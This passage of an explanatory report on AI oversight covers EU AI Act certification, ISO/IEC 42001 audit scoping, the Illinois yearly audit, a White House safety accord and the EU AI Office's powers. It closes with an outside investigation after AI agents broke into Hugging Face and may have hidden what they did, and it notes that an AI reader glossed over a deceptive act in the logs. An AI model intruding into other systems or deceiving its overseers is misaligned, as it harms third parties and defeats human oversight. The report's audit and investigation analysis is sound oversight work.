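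The original matters because someone must be able to check the note against it. The auditor can, because she has a right to unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act. State officials can ask for the audit report, but the developer may give them the redacted version. The EU's AI Office has better access to the main safety document, because signatories to the Code send it their Model Reports without redactions unless national security law requires them.

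The Illinois act does not list failing to keep an original among the violations that carry a fine. The duty still has some force, because the yearly audit covers it and the auditor must describe any material deviation. A developer can also make its retention periods enforceable by writing them into its frontier AI framework.

### Privacy and confidentiality

Chatbot logs contain details of people's illnesses, quarrels and business plans. European data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in force, allows a company to keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. FDM's *Data Retention Policy* (2026), which follows the equivalent British rule, tells staff to keep records for a defined need and not "just in case". A provider that stores every conversation for ten years because a reviewer might want one would have trouble defending that practice.

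Reviewers rarely need the conversations, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. Larkmoor can keep the event record (time, version, filter result, action taken) for 18 months and delete the text after 30 days unless someone has flagged it. A reviewer can use the event records alone to check that the filters ran on every release. She needs some text to check that the filters made the right decisions, but a small random sample with the names removed is usually enough.

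Users can also ask a company to erase their data. In the EU, the company can refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal duty under EU or member state law, so Larkmoor probably could not rely on the Illinois act to refuse a request from a user in Lisbon.

Larkmoor can erase a user's conversation even though nobody can change its log. It encrypts each conversation with a separate key, stores the encrypted text outside the log, and records only that text's fingerprint in the log. When a user asks for erasure, Larkmoor destroys the text and the key. The fingerprint stays, so the log still passes its checks, but nobody can recover the conversation from it.

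Some business customers will buy a model only if the provider keeps none of their prompts, so Larkmoor cannot investigate misuse on those accounts. It could require these customers to keep the logs themselves and hand them over after an incident. This protects confidentiality, but the customer may be the one misusing the model, so Larkmoor should at least keep the fingerprints.

### Candid records as evidence in court

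Fear of lawsuits discourages candid notes of every kind, including honest release records. If an engineer writes that a test was too short, an injured person's lawyer may use that note in court. The Illinois exemption from public-records requests, which also covers auditors' papers held by the state, would not prevent this, because a court can still order the company to produce its own copies. The act gives injured people no right to sue over breaches of its rules, but they can sue under other laws and use the same records.

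Keeping fewer records is a risky way to avoid liability. The UK Government, in its statutory records code for public authorities, accepts that information can become a liability, but advises them to manage records properly and dispose of them once there is no reason to keep them. If a company destroys electronic records to keep them from an opponent in an expected lawsuit, a US federal court may presume that they were unfavourable to the company. A company with no record of a decision also cannot show that it took care.

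Staff can reduce the danger by writing precisely. "The testers had six days, and I think they need three weeks" is more useful to a reviewer than "this is insane", and less damaging in court. Managers should also record their answer to each objection. A jury may forgive a company that considered a warning and gave a sensible reason for going ahead, but probably not one that never replied.

Legislators could offer more protection. Since 2005, US law has kept certain safety analyses by hospitals out of most court cases, while patients' original medical records remain available as evidence. A similar rule for AI would protect the discussion in a safety review but not the logs, test results or release decisions. It would probably make staff more candid. But injured people could lose their best proof that the company knew of a danger, so the rule should not cover warnings that staff gave before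 a release.

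## Certifying processes before release

Good records let an outsider check how a provider works, but before a model or system goes on sale, someone still has to judge whether the provider's processes are good enough. There are four main ways to do this. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system either assesses itself or applies to a notified body, depending on what the system does. Any organisation can pay a private certifier to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001. Developers of the most capable models send documents to a public office, which does not have to reply.

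### Self-assessment under Annex VI

Larkmoor's hiring tool takes the first route. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* lists three checks that the provider carries out itself. First, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17 of the Act. It then examines the technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. Finally, it verifies that the tool's development process and the plan for monitoring it after sale match the documentation.

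The first check covers the most ground. The European Commission's *Article 17*, a page in its online guide to the Act, lists thirteen elements that a provider must cover in written policies, procedures and instructions. For the hiring tool, Larkmoor could turn them into questions like these:

| Element of Article 17 | A question for Larkmoor's assessor |
|---|---|
| (a) Strategy for complying with the law, including how to handle modifications | Who decides whether a new model in the tool requires a new assessment? |
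| (b) Design and its verification | Which test verified each design requirement? |
| (c) Development, quality control and quality assurance | Did a second engineer review the last ten code changes? |
| (d) Tests before, during and after development, and their frequency | When did staff last compare the tool's rankings of men and women? |
| (e) Technical specifications and standards | What does the team do where no harmonised standard applies? |
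| (f) Data management | Can staff trace the training CVs to their sources? |
| (g) Risk management | What did the team change after it found that career gaps lowered a ranking? |
| (h) Monitoring after sale | Who reads complaints from rejected applicants? |
| (i) Reporting of serious incidents | Can the night shift find the right authority's address? |
| (j) Communication with authorities, customers and others | Who answers if an authority asks for the technical file? |
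| (k) Record-keeping | Do last year's test results still exist? |
| (l) Resources, including security of supply | What happens if the cloud supplier fails? |
| (m) Accountability of managers and staff | Who is responsible for each of the twelve elements above? |

Smaller providers can cover the elements more simply, as long as their systems still comply with the Act. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a non-binding *Quality management system guideline*. For element (h), the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template, according to the law-firm timetable *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

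After the checks, Larkmoor signs an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the tool meets the Act's requirements. Under the amended Act, marked up in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signing makes Larkmoor legally responsible for the tool's compliance. Larkmoor keeps the declaration for ten years and gives authorities a copy if they ask. It also adds the CE marking, the EU's general sign of conformity, and registers the tool in an EU database. When a notified body has assessed a system, its identification number follows the CE marking, so a buyer who sees no number knows that the provider assessed itself.

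The main incentive to be honest is the chance that an authority will later request the technical file and find the declaration false. Larkmoor could make the self-assessment more credible by having its internal auditors, not the tool's developers, do the three checks. The Act does not require this, but the change would cost little.

### Assessment by a notified body under Annex VII

The Act prescribes self-assessment for all eight areas of high-risk use in Annex III except biometrics, so Larkmoor could not choose to have a notified body certify its hiring tool. A biometrics provider needs a notified body unless it has fully applied harmonised standards, and even then it may choose to use one. If the EU has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body assesses only the restricted part.

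According to a recital to the Act, few systems take this route because professional certifiers have experience of product safety, and the other listed uses pose different kinds of risk. The Act therefore limits the certifiers' role "at least in an initial phase". The worry is reasonable, since engineers have tested lift brakes for more than a century, but there is no comparably settled test for whether a tool ranks job applicants fairly.

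Manufacturers of regulated products that contain AI, such as medical devices, follow the procedure in the law covering that product. Notified bodies that already certify those products must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules begin to apply. After a national authority approves a body, other member states and the Commission have between two weeks and two months to object, depending on the evidence of the body's competence. Manufacturers could easily face a queue for certification in spring 2028.

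Suppose Larkmoor builds a second tool, which a railway company uses to search station footage for a missing child's face. If Larkmoor has applied only some of the relevant standards, it needs a notified body and can choose which one. If the tool were for the police, a public market surveillance authority would act as the notified body.

The procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII* has two parts, the first of which concerns the company. Larkmoor sends a notified body the documentation of its quality management system, a list of every AI system it covers, and the technical documentation for each one. Larkmoor also declares that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body. The notified body reviewing the application then decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17, and gives its reasons.

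In the second part, the body examines the tool's technical file and, where necessary, gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can demand more evidence or tests, and if Larkmoor's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. It gets access to the trained model's parameters only if every other reasonable way of checking has proved insufficient and it has justified its request.

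Say Larkmoor reports that the tool recognises 94% of the faces in its test set. Young children make up 8% of that set. The notified body tests the tool on them separately and finds that it recognises 71% of young children, the people it is most likely to be searching for, and 96% of everyone else, because the training data contained too few young children. The body refuses the certificate and explains what is wrong with the data, and Larkmoor has to retrain the model before it can apply again. Larkmoor can't quietly try a more lenient body, because notified bodies must tell one another about refusals.

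If the tool passes, Larkmoor gets an approval of its quality management system and a certificate for the tool. Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, the certificate lasts at most four years for a system listed in Annex III and five for AI in a regulated product. The notified body can renew it after a reassessment, or suspend, restrict or withdraw it if the tool stops meeting the requirements and Larkmoor does not correct the fault in time. The body carries out periodic audits, and Larkmoor must tell it about planned changes that could affect compliance. Larkmoor still signs its own declaration, so the certificate does not shift responsibility to the notified body.

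### The European quality-management standard

Article 17 covers its thirteen elements in little more than a page, and two careful companies could read "resource management" very differently. A draft European standard, prEN 18286, adds detail. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC released it for consultation on 30 October 2025. The law firm CMS explains in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that the draft turns Article 17 into specific controls that a company can implement and an auditor can check.

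CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 as EN 18286:2026. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act.

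CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* equated "quality" with compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. A provider with an excellent quality management system could therefore make a slow, expensive hiring tool that employers dislike.

The main attraction of a harmonised standard is the presumption of conformity, which means an authority must assume that a provider following the standard complies with the law unless it can show otherwise. CMS expected EN 18286 to have this effect once the EU cited it. But Article 40 grants the presumption for the requirements on high-risk systems themselves, which are in one section of the Act, while Article 17 is in the next. The 2026 amendments mention both sections in the provision requiring the Commission to request standards, but the sentence that grants the presumption still leaves out the section with Article 17. Larkmoor should still follow EN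 18286, but it would be unwise to treat it as complete protection until an authority or a court has settled the point.

EN 18286 is also not enough to let a biometrics provider assess itself. Self-assessment depends on standards for the system's own requirements, and in July CEN-CENELEC still described the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as part of a wider set to come.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 certification works

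CEPA, a policy institute that works on transatlantic relations, calls ISO/IEC 42001 AI's "first global trust mark". The standard requires an organisation to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Applicants pay private certification bodies to inspect them. ISO, the international standards organisation that publishes the standard with the International Electrotechnical Commission, does not carry out inspections.

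The applicant first defines which products, teams, sites and activities the management system covers, and states its role, for example whether it develops AI systems or only uses them. It then assesses the risks within that scope and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the reason for including or excluding each of the standard's 38 reference controls. These controls cover subjects such as data quality, impact assessment and suppliers. Before the certifier arrives, the applicant must also audit itself and have its managers review the results.

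The certifier's audit has two stages. In stage 1, auditors read the documents and judge whether the applicant is ready. They might find that the scope is unclear or that nobody has done the internal audit. In stage 2, they check whether staff follow the documents by interviewing people and comparing a sample of records with the procedures. A serious failure blocks the certificate until the applicant corrects it, while a minor one usually needs an agreed plan for correcting it. Someone at the certifier who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

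Auditors who specialize in factory quality or office security may not know what to ask about a language model. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. A certifier must show that its audit teams understand AI technology and its risks as well as auditing, and that it gives them enough time. Accreditation means that a national body has checked the certifier. Buyers should look for it because unaccredited companies can also issue certificates. CEPA reports that in January 2026 the British Standards Institution became the first certifier accredited under the UK's scheme for ISO/IEC 42001.

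ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so even a competent audit leaves the most important judgement to the applicant. If Larkmoor decided it was acceptable for its model to answer half of all questions about biological weapons, recorded its reasons and had the right manager approve them, it might still conform. An auditor could object that the risk assessment was careless, but could not cite a clause that sets a lower limit.

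The work of getting certified may still be worth doing. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, told CEPA that standards gave the company structure for managing AI risks, data security and privacy. Voica has an interest in saying so, but a company that has never assigned each risk an owner will probably benefit from having to do it before an audit.

### Who holds certificates, and for what

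CEPA names six well-known companies with certified management systems: AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM. It adds that AWS, Google and Microsoft have certified only parts of their AI operations. Microsoft's certificate, for example, covers Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. IBM obtained one for its Granite models, which AIAL's tracker lists as missing recent training-data summaries. A certified management system does not guarantee that a company files every document the law requires.

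Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January of that year. Schellman, a certifier approved by an American accreditation body, issued it. ISO/IEC 42006 had not yet been published, so Schellman could not have applied its new competence rules to that first audit. The announcement describes testing, monitoring and oversight in general terms but does not give the certificate's scope. Anthropic's support page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the credentials for its commercial products, and another page covers consumer products. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) describes the standard but does not specify which parts of the company the certificate covers. A buyer can look for the scope in the certificate itself, which Anthropic makes available through its Trust Center.

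It is less clear whether OpenAI is certified. OpenAI states that it "maintains" an ISO/IEC 42001 management system for its consumer and business products and models, as both producer and provider. But it uses the word "certifications" only for its information security and privacy systems, not for this one. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), which lists the audited frameworks for each product, does not include ISO/IEC 42001, and neither does the list of certificates on OpenAI's *Trust Portal*. CEPA may have seen a certificate that these pages omit. Customers who need to be sure can ask OpenAI for the certificate and check its scope and the certifier's name.

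### Larkmoor chooses a scope

Suppose Larkmoor has 1,500 employees and wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before a trade fair. It could choose any of three scopes:

| | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The customer-support assistant, run from the Dublin office | Training data, evaluation, security, release and incident response for all models | Every AI activity in the company |
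| Staff covered | 45 | 400 | 1,500 |
| Auditors' working days | 7 | 25 | 40 |

The narrow scope is tempting because it leaves the Dublin team with fewer controls to meet. The team does not train models but gets them from Larkmoor's research division, which the statement of applicability treats as a supplier. It therefore excludes twelve of the 38 controls, mostly those on training data and development, and gives an accurate reason for each exclusion. It meets the control on suppliers by sending the research division a yearly questionnaire.

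The stage 2 auditors pick 20 customer complaints and find that staff answered two of them late. Larkmoor promises to add a reminder to its software and gets the certificate. Everyone has acted honestly, and the certificate is valid.

But the certificate's scope leaves out the script that dropped the decimal commas from the Portuguese forum, the filter that recognised only English drug names, the model weights, and the people who can stop a release. Larkmoor could have thrown away its release records and fired its chief risk officer in the week of the audit and still been certified. Its press release, "Larkmoor achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification", would still be true, but an employer buying the hiring tool would very likely assume the certificate covered the tool.

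A less obvious problem with the wide scope is that it leaves the auditors little time per employee. They have one day for every six or seven employees in Dublin, but only one for every 37 or 38 across the whole company. Under the wide scope, they would spend some of their time on the marketing department's translation software and might read only two or three of the year's release records. Under the middle scope, they have one day for every 16 employees and spend it on the work that could cause serious harm.

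Larkmoor can test a proposed scope by listing every team that could have prevented each of its last few serious incidents and checking whether the scope includes them. The narrow scope fails this test because it leaves out at least one team that could have prevented the fever-syrup answer. The company can still start small to learn how an audit works, provided that it advertises the scope as prominently as the certificate. A buyer should ask for the scope and, if the company will share it, the statement of applicability, because the exclusions are often more informative than the certificate.

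A notified body's approval is harder to narrow in this way, since the provider's quality management system must cover all thirteen elements of Article 17 for each listed system. The approval still applies only to those systems. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate cannot replace compliance with EN 18286. CEPA notes that the two standards overlap, but that ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management in general while EN 18286 covers specific legal duties. CEPA expects large companies to adopt both and small vendors to struggle with the cost.

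### Filing without approval

Larkmoor's general-purpose models fall under the fourth route, in which the provider files documents and proceeds. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the criteria for systemic risk. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission's decision determines which duties apply but does not cover whether the model is ready for release.

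A provider that has signed the EU's Code of Practice sends two documents to the AI Office, a safety framework and a Model Report. It has to adopt the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and give the office access within five business days of adopting it. If the provider uses all the time allowed, the office would have about one working week to review a new framework before launch. The Model Report, which contains the test results, may arrive on launch day or later, so the office could hardly use it to approve the release.

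Filing still gives outsiders more than self-assessment does. The AI Office receives the framework and the report without having to ask, whereas the technical file for Larkmoor's hiring tool could go unread for ten years. The provider also has to commit in writing before anyone knows how the release will turn out, which makes it harder to invent a justification afterwards.

If the office says nothing about a Model Report, experts may have studied it and found nothing wrong, or nobody may have opened it. If Larkmoor told customers that it had "submitted its safety case to the EU", many would assume the EU had approved it. A regulator could prevent this confusion by publicly marking each filing as received, read or examined.

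### Certifying behaviour instead of processes

None of these four routes gives a customer a certified failure rate for a model. Some researchers would certify that rate statistically. A tester defines the kind of conversation the certificate covers, draws test prompts from it at random, and counts the failures.

If a model fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes all of n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops below 5% when p is larger than about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that the model fails less than once in 1,000 conversations. For a chatbot with a million conversations a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures daily. Certifying a rate below one in a million would require about three million tests without a failure.

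Unlike a process certificate, this test gives the buyer a number, but the number applies only to the kind of conversation in the sample. If 3% of Larkmoor's 3,000 prompts were in Portuguese, only 90 tested the model in that language, and the same calculation rules out only failure rates above 3.3% for Portuguese speakers. The test gives no assurance about attackers, who look for prompts that work instead of picking them at random. Like any product test, it also covers only one version of the model.

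A provider can also cheat without falsifying any results. Suppose the model's true failure rate is exactly at the limit, so that a test wrongly passes it 5% of the time. If Larkmoor draws five fresh samples and reports only the best, the chance of a wrong pass rises to 23%. The reported result wouldn't reveal this, so an auditor would have to check the process by counting the samples in the test logs. A statistical certificate is worth having for harms that are common enough to count, such as wrong doses or biased rankings, but only if someone has checked the provider's testing records. It is of little use for catastrophes that must not happen even once.

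### Should certification be compulsory?

In their comments to NTIA, the Center for AI Safety and OpenAI supported compulsory certification or licences for frontier models. One argument for such rules is that later penalties cannot repair some harms. Larkmoor cannot recall model weights once they are stolen or published. If its model helped cause an epidemic, the damage could exceed everything the company owns, so the prospect of paying compensation would not make it careful enough. A licence requirement also protects careful companies from less careful rivals. If Larkmoor delays a release for two weeks of extra tests, it loses customers to a competitor that skips them, unless both have to do the tests.

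Engine's objection that licences protect established companies rests mainly on fixed costs. Suppose a licence costs $2 million in fees and staff time. That is 0.25% of Larkmoor's $800 million revenue, but half the annual revenue of a startup that brings in $4 million. The startup might also have nothing to sell while it waits for the licence. Established companies can send more experts to the committees that write the standards, and may favour rules that match what they already do. To reduce these disadvantages, the AI Act requires notified bodies to avoid unnecessary burdens on small providers, but it does not let them lower the level of protection.

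The strength of the objection depends on who would need the licence. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so a company that can afford that can afford $2 million more. If the licence applied only above that threshold, most startups would never need one. The objection is much stronger against compulsory certificates for ordinary high-risk uses such as hiring tools, which a company of six people could build. It will also get stronger at the frontier if the threshold isn't raised, because smaller companies will cross it as computing becomes cheaper.

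Licensing every model version would be difficult even with unlimited funding. Ten developers on Larkmoor's schedule would submit about 85 versions a year. If each review took three months, the regulator would have about 21 in progress at any time, and would need staff who understood the models nearly as well as their developers. Licensing would also delay fixes. Larkmoor's wrong answer about fever syrup would stay online for three months while the regulator reviewed the correction. The AI Act lets an authority admit a high-risk system before its assessment is complete for exceptional reasons, such as protecting life and health. A licensing law would need a similar exception for urgent fixes.

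Licensing the developer would avoid most of these difficulties. The regulator would examine ten companies instead of 85 versions. It would review the parts of each company's process that change slowly: who can refuse a release, which tests are compulsory, how the company protects the weights and how fast it can stop a model. A developer that lost its licence could not release anything until it had corrected the fault. Licensing seems the most workable form of compulsory certification for frontier models. The regulator would also need the power to stop a particular release, since a licensed company can still produce a dangerous model.

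The EU can tighten its rules for high-risk systems without a new law. Article 43 lets the Commission extend assessment by notified bodies to the seven areas where providers now assess themselves. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It will have little evidence on either until the rules have applied for a year or two, so Larkmoor's hiring tool will probably keep its self-signed declaration until at least 2029.

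## Reviewing processes after release

A certifier who visits before release can check what staff have done so far and what they plan to do. Only a later review can establish whether they keep to the plan once customers are waiting. That review may be a yearly audit, a regulator's inquiry, or an investigation after something has gone wrong. How much reviewers learn depends largely on who chose the questions and who chose the evidence.

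### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with Section 10 of the act, which contains the rules on frontier AI frameworks. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later.

The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. Accountants developed the auditing standards mainly for financial accounts, so the first auditors of AI developers will have a lot of freedom to decide how much evidence is enough.

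The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict both note-taking and copying. A strict ban on notes would make a serious audit close to impossible, since she would have to compare dozens of approvals from memory. An auditor should agree on the rules for note-taking before she signs the contract.

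Her report has to cover several subjects. Larkmoor's might look like this:

| What the act requires | Larkmoor's report for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Whether the developer substantially complied | Yes, with one material deviation |
| Each material deviation, the reason for it, and any recommendations | Outside testers had six days with one release, although the framework promises 14. Managers had promised a customer an earlier date. Only the chief risk officer should be able to shorten a test. |
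| A detailed assessment of internal controls, including the power of senior staff | The chief risk officer delayed two of nine releases, and nobody overruled her |
| The people who did the audit, and their conflicts of interest | Five auditors. One worked for Larkmoor until 2026 and did not examine her old team. |
| The method, and the kind of information the auditor reviewed | All nine release records, 59 access approvals and 14 interviews, but not the monitors' source code |
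| The lead auditor's signature | Signed on 1 June 2029 |

If Larkmoor receives the report on the day of the signature, it has 30 days, until 1 July, to publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The 30 days run from receipt, but the act sets no deadline for the auditor, so a developer could hire one in December and get the report the following autumn. A court might decide that a yearly duty implies a yearly report, but Larkmoor can avoid the argument by putting a delivery date in the contract.

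Section 10 also covers the transparency reports that accompany new models, the regular summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements. Section 15 contains the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. If Larkmoor learned of such an incident on 3 March and reported it on 3 April, it would break the law, but the auditor's statutory task would not directly include that breach.

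She may still be able to assess the late report under the framework, which Larkmoor has to follow and which must cover the response to such incidents. If the framework repeats the 72-hour deadline, the late report is also a deviation from Section 10. If the framework only commits Larkmoor to "respond promptly", she has a much weaker basis for finding a deviation. A developer that wants a useful audit should therefore copy its reporting deadlines into the framework.

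The act sets no minimum for any safety threshold, so the auditor only has to check that staff applied Larkmoor's own limit of 50 out of 100 biology problems. A rival with a limit of 80 could get an equally clean report. The required assessment of internal controls is broad enough for a confident auditor to comment on a careless limit, but a cautious auditor could choose not to.

### The White House accord

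Some of Larkmoor's larger rivals should have auditors a year earlier. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of controls and audits in the two-page accord. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that faults get fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure problems are fixed.

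This is close to the division of responsibilities in the EU's Code of Practice, but the Code calls for outside auditors only where appropriate, while the accord includes them for every signatory. In Illinois, auditors mainly check whether the developer complied with the act and with its own framework. The accord has auditors check whether the controls work, which is a better test because a company can follow a weak control perfectly.

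The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to putting minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same day.

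These dates are in an awkward order. The companies will hire auditors a month before the standards for the audit are due. The board committee could review compliance before the auditor has examined anything. If a company asks its new auditor to help write the standards in January, she will later have to judge her own work.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for completing the audits. The pledges are also voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation, and Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. None of the accord's four layers, as Mascellino describes them, includes publishing the auditor's findings. By February 2027, outsiders may know that six companies have auditors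 without knowing anything about what those auditors have seen.

The accord could still be useful if the companies go beyond it. A signatory that publishes the auditor's name, the scope of the work and a completion date would give the public something to check. From 2028, a signatory covered by the Illinois act could also commission one audit that covers both questions.

### Testing a control on a sample

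An auditor doesn't have time to read everything, so she tests most controls on a sample. Suppose Larkmoor approved 2,400 requests for access to its model weights in 2028. Each approval should have a reason, an end date and an approver with the right authority. The auditor numbers the approvals, uses a computer to pick 59 at random, and finds no faults.

The calculation is the same as for a series of random test prompts. If 5% of approvals were faulty, the chance of picking 59 sound ones would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%, so the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 5%. A sample of 58 would be too small, because the chance would be slightly above 5%. To conclude with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, she would need 299 approvals without a fault.

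Even if the auditor finds no faults in the 59 approvals she samples, more than a hundred of the 2,400 could be faulty, since 5% of 2,400 is 120. One of those could have let a thief in. If she finds one fault in the 59, she can rule out only fault rates above about 8%. To allow for one fault and still support the 5% figure, she has to plan from the start to sample 93 approvals.

The calculation fails if Larkmoor picks the sample. Suppose 240 of the approvals, or 10%, are faulty. Only about 1 in 500 random samples of 59 would contain no faulty approvals. Larkmoor's staff could produce such a sample every time, because they would have 2,160 sound approvals to choose from. They could do the same if half the approvals were faulty, so the auditor would learn almost nothing about the rest from the sample.

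This can happen without any dishonesty. If an auditor asks for "some typical examples", a helpful manager will probably send the files that are complete and easy to find. If Larkmoor cannot find one of the 59 files and offers another in its place, the auditor should refuse the substitute and count the missing file as a fault.

The auditor also needs a complete list to sample from. A sample of approvals can't reveal that an engineer opened the weights without asking anyone, because no approval exists. She should take a second sample from the access log, of 59 occasions when someone opened the weights, and look for the approval for each one.

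Sampling is also of little use for a control that staff rarely carry out, such as the release gate. Larkmoor made nine release decisions in 2028. If one was rushed and the auditor reads three of the nine at random, she has a two-in-three chance of missing it, so she should read all nine. If she finds no fault, she will know a good deal about those decisions but little about the gate's reliability, because a gate that failed 28% of the time would still produce nine clean decisions in about one year out of twenty.

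Waiting for 59 release decisions would take more than six years, and by then Larkmoor would have changed its staff and probably its procedure. When a control is rarely used, the auditor has to study each case in more depth. She can rerun one of the evaluations, interview the people named in each record separately, and compare the date of the decision with the date the test results arrived. She could also arrange a drill in which Larkmoor submits a file with a missing test for approval, and see whether anyone refuses to sign.

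### Requests from the EU's AI Office

An auditor follows a plan that the provider knows in advance, but a regulator can ask questions at any time. For general-purpose models, Articles 91 to 93 of the EU AI Act let the Commission, acting mostly through its AI Office, start by requesting documents and go on to examine the model and demand changes.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may first discuss the problem informally with the provider, in what the Act calls a structured dialogue. A formal request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. It must also warn the provider of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may send the reply, but the provider remains responsible for it.

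Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself, after consulting the board on which the member states sit. It can do so when the provider's information is not enough to assess compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can demand access to the model through the interface that customers' software uses or by other technical means, including source code.

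Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a provider comply with its duties, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about that risk. If the provider offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

In its first formal requests, in August 2026, the AI Office used only the mildest of these powers. Euractiv reported that the EU had asked developers to detail their safety practices. Unlike a company that invites a reviewer, a developer that receives such a request still risks a fine if it ignores it.

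Suppose the office asks Larkmoor for every biology test that staff planned for release 32, including tests they dropped. Larkmoor lists six tests and omits a seventh that staff abandoned halfway. Larkmoor could be fined for the incomplete reply, but the office cannot detect the omission from the list alone. If it had also asked for the outside testers' contracts and invoices, it might have found a payment for work that is not on the list.

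The office should also ask for existing records, such as the release record, before asking for explanations, because lawyers who write a reply months later know what worries the regulator.

### What investigators could see at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is probably the most informative public example of an outside review after an AI incident, because it describes the investigators' access, and the limits on that access, as carefully as the findings.

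Two METR staff and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days. They had agreed seven questions with the company on 29 July. These covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, and whether the agents had cooperated or hidden what they did. The last, which OpenAI requested, was whether the cybersecurity test itself had contributed to the misconduct. OpenAI also set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the final week.

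| Evidence | What the investigators got | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' messages to one another | More than 70,000 messages and files from the main channel | Messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, probably a small share |
| Logs of the agents' actions and reasoning | About 1,300, which OpenAI attested were unredacted | Small parts of most logs, and exact times for nearly all individual actions |
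| The models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents involved | The research model behind the other 95% or so, which OpenAI stated its own researchers could not use either |
| OpenAI's staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers | – |
| OpenAI's systems | Extra data on request, several times | Direct access |

The investigation was planned as a single two-day visit. During the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 logs, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out in a draft that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back a third time and supplied 1,196 logs from a simpler search for every agent that had used the main channel. The investigators already had some of these logs.

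To test whether the new set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the log of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the set included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the messages and a little over 90% of the activity on the channel. As in the test of Larkmoor's access log, the investigators chose the sample themselves and compared one record with another, so they did not have to accept OpenAI's word that the logs were complete.

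Reading the logs was harder than getting them. Many were millions of tokens long, far too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in computing credits for this work. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets, and a third summarised a deceptive act without making the deception clear.

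GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. METR found no case in which the model lied about the logs, but could not rule it out. METR thinks a person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI. An investigator in this position should have a model from another developer read at least part of the evidence, if the company can find a safe way to allow it.

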